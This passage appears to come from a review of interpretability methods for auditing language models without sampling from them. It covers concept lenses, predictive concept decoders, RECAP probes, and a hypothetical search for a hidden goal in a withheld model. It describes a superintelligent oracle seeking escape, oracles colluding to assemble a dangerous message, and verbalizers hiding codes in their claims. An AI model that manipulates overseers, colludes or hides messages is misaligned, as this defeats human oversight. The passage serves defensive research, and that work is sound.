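| Source of the phrases | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Studied model, guided by the Jacobian lens | 23–47% |
| Studied model, guided by a newer lens (R-lens) | 40–62% |
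| Studied model, with the right phrase added | 80–99% |
| Fixed list of 38,400 phrases, scored by an older method | 20–24% |

The scoring works well when the right phrase is on the list. The fixed list contained only about a quarter of the right phrases, which accounts for most of the failures. For a model that must not generate text, the hard part is therefore drawing up the list.

The phrase vectors also allow a causal test. The researchers replaced one concept's vector in an activation with another's, such as the vector for the concept needed to answer a paired question. The answer to the paired question then entered the model's top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random vectors. Reading a ranking requires no sampling, so researchers could run a test like this on a model they never allow to generate text.

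The readings can also show something missing from a model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both the consistent and the contradictory version of a puzzle, but for the contradictory version, the method ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly.

### A short list of concepts before the answer

Another approach limits how much of the activation reaches the decoder. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, place an encoder between the studied model and the decoder. For each token, it compares the activation $a$ with 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 strongest matches and discards the rest:

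$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The decoder receives only $a'$ and a question. To train the encoder and decoder, the researchers ran the studied model on 32 tokens of web text, passed the activations of the last 16 tokens through the encoder, and trained the decoder to predict the next 16 tokens. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it selects can't be tailored to a particular answer. Other models label the concepts afterwards, using passages that activate them.

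This design restricts only the decoder's input. The decoder is still a copy of the studied model with a LoRA adapter, and it can write as much as any other decoder and add any content from its own weights. The concept list is the safer part, and people can read it without running the decoder. A choice of 16 concepts carries at most about 196 bits per token, not counting how strongly each concept is active.

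Researchers can also use the list to check the decoder. Llama-3.1-8B refused 50 harmful requests, and the reason in its replies was usually the user's safety. Legal liability came up in about half of the decoder's answers, and in 48 of the 50 cases one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. But that label also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many unrelated prompts.

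A second case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about such comparisons, while date-related concepts were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

The restriction sometimes loses information that an auditor needs. On one of three tricks for making Llama describe dangerous acts, removing the encoder more than tripled how often the decoder recognized what was happening. But on another, where the user presents the request as a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts did best, at 50%, while every other method stayed below 30%.

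The labels are often too crude to read on their own. When Llama inferred that a user was male, the relevant concepts were labelled "Jeff" and "Luis". An ordinary sparse autoencoder also found more concepts directly relevant to an idea the researchers had added to the activations. If people will read only the list and never run the decoder, a sparse autoencoder may be the better choice.

### Training a model so that probes can check it

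Linear probes produce only numbers, but the information an auditor wants may not be in a form that a probe can read. Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the studied model to fix this. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors count towards the model's own training loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{text loss} + w \times \text{fact loss}$$

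The text loss is the usual one for predicting text, the fact loss measures the classifiers' errors, and $w$ sets the weight of the fact loss. The model therefore learns to store those facts where a linear probe can read them. Researchers then fit new probes to check whether this worked.

Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, where the facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. New probes ranked a passage containing the word above one without it 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% without RECAP. The text-prediction loss rose by 0.010, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words instead of 64, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which makes the model about 15% to 22% more uncertain about each next token.

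A probe of this kind can check what a verbalizer writes. Dingeto had an adversary replace a true word in a description with the false one that kept the reconstruction score highest. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51%, or about chance, for the ordinary probe.

The protection covers only the chosen facts. For words left out of RECAP's training, the probe was no better than an ordinary one. RECAP also has to be part of the model's training, and its effect wears off within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless the developer keeps applying it. The facts may not affect the model's behavior, because altering them in the activation changed almost nothing.

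RECAP is harder to apply to hidden goals than to word lists, because a developer would need to know the model's real goals during training to label them. It is better suited to concrete facts, such as whether the model has just read a password or the name of a dangerous chemical.

### Yes/no answers and paraphrases

Before these decoders existed, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) asked in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* how people could safely use an AI that would manipulate them if it could. They assumed the worst case, in which the AI is superintelligent, wants above all to escape, and can find a message that would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe, which may be as short as "yes" and "no".

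A scored list has the same structure. If a program reports only the best of 20 words that the researchers chose, each reading carries at most 4.3 bits. The program should withhold the exact scores, which could carry much more information.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that individually safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If both oracles would gain from an escape, each could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about rewards beyond its next answer.

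Their solution is to check each answer before asking the next question. An auditor can do this when a reading predicts the model's next token, but usually not when it describes a goal. Limiting the number of readings is more practical, because asking a yes/no question at every layer and token of a document produces many bits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system checks it. Training a natural language autoencoder is similar in that the reconstructor determines the reward and no person needs to read the descriptions. But unlike the reconstructor, the oracle's automatic system checks whether the answer is true.

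Researchers who need full descriptions can have an unrelated model paraphrase them and then discard the originals. This should remove signals carried by word choice, and it keeps the decoder's exact words away from readers and out of training data. Tests on released autoencoders suggest that paraphrasing loses little of the information used to reconstruct the activations.

Paraphrasing can't remove codes carried by the claims themselves. Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs on small models with synthetic text, where the verbalizers stated false facts that their own reconstructors relied on. When Dingeto switched to a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these false claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Researchers could use a separately trained reconstructor to look for codes that paraphrasing leaves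 in place. The paraphrasing model also has to read the original description, so it should have no tools and no memory of earlier ones.

### Looking for a hidden goal in a withheld model

Suppose a company has withheld a model, and a team there wants to know whether the model pursues a hidden goal. The team may run the model on any text but may not sample from it or a copy. The team also has an earlier version of the model that it trusts, and an autoencoder built from that version.

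| Method | What it could tell the team | What the team would have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Whether activations resemble examples of one suspected goal | A number |
| RECAP | Nothing, unless the developer had used it in training with reliable labels for goals | A number |
| Concept list | Which topics are more active than in the earlier version | Labels written in advance |
| Scored candidates | Which goal on a list fits best | Entries from the team's own list |
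| Verbalizer from the earlier version | Possible goals that nobody had listed | Paragraphs written with the earlier version's weights |
| Decoder from another family | Possibly the same, but so far tested only on the content of short texts | Answers written by an unrelated model |

The scored list is the safest way to compare specific goals, but the team doesn't yet know what to put on it. To start, the team could use the earlier version's verbalizer to describe the difference between the two models' activations on a short neutral prompt. In their study of which positions to decode, Torrielli and colleagues report that the released verbalizers generate about 130 tokens per description, so four descriptions at each of 19 positions would total about 10,000 tokens.

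Nobody on the team needs to read all of this. An unrelated model could extract every phrase that might name a goal and restate each one in a few plain words. The team would then add controls to the list: some goals it has no reason to suspect, and any that also appear when it decodes a harmlessly fine-tuned version of the model under study. Controls are useful because a verbalizer may produce some ideas for every model, as it did with "book" and "song".

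The team can then score the list on the withheld model's activations, using the Concept Lens method without its proposal step. If "promote the company's products" ranks first for the withheld model but much lower for the earlier version, the team has a specific suspicion to test. It could remove that concept's vector while the model processes a request for shopping advice, and check whether the company's brand drops in the next-token ranking. A drop would show that the concept affects the recommendation, though a harmless association with the brand could cause the same drop.

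The search might also find nothing. The earlier version may already have had the goal, in which case subtracting its activations would remove the evidence. The team should therefore decode whole activations as well. The goal might appear only during long reasoning that the team hasn't allowed the model to write. Or the earlier version's verbalizer may be unable to describe the goal. The team could then build a verbalizer from the withheld model, like the one that named the fictitious Oxford study in the auditing game, but the team would have to let a copy of that model write.
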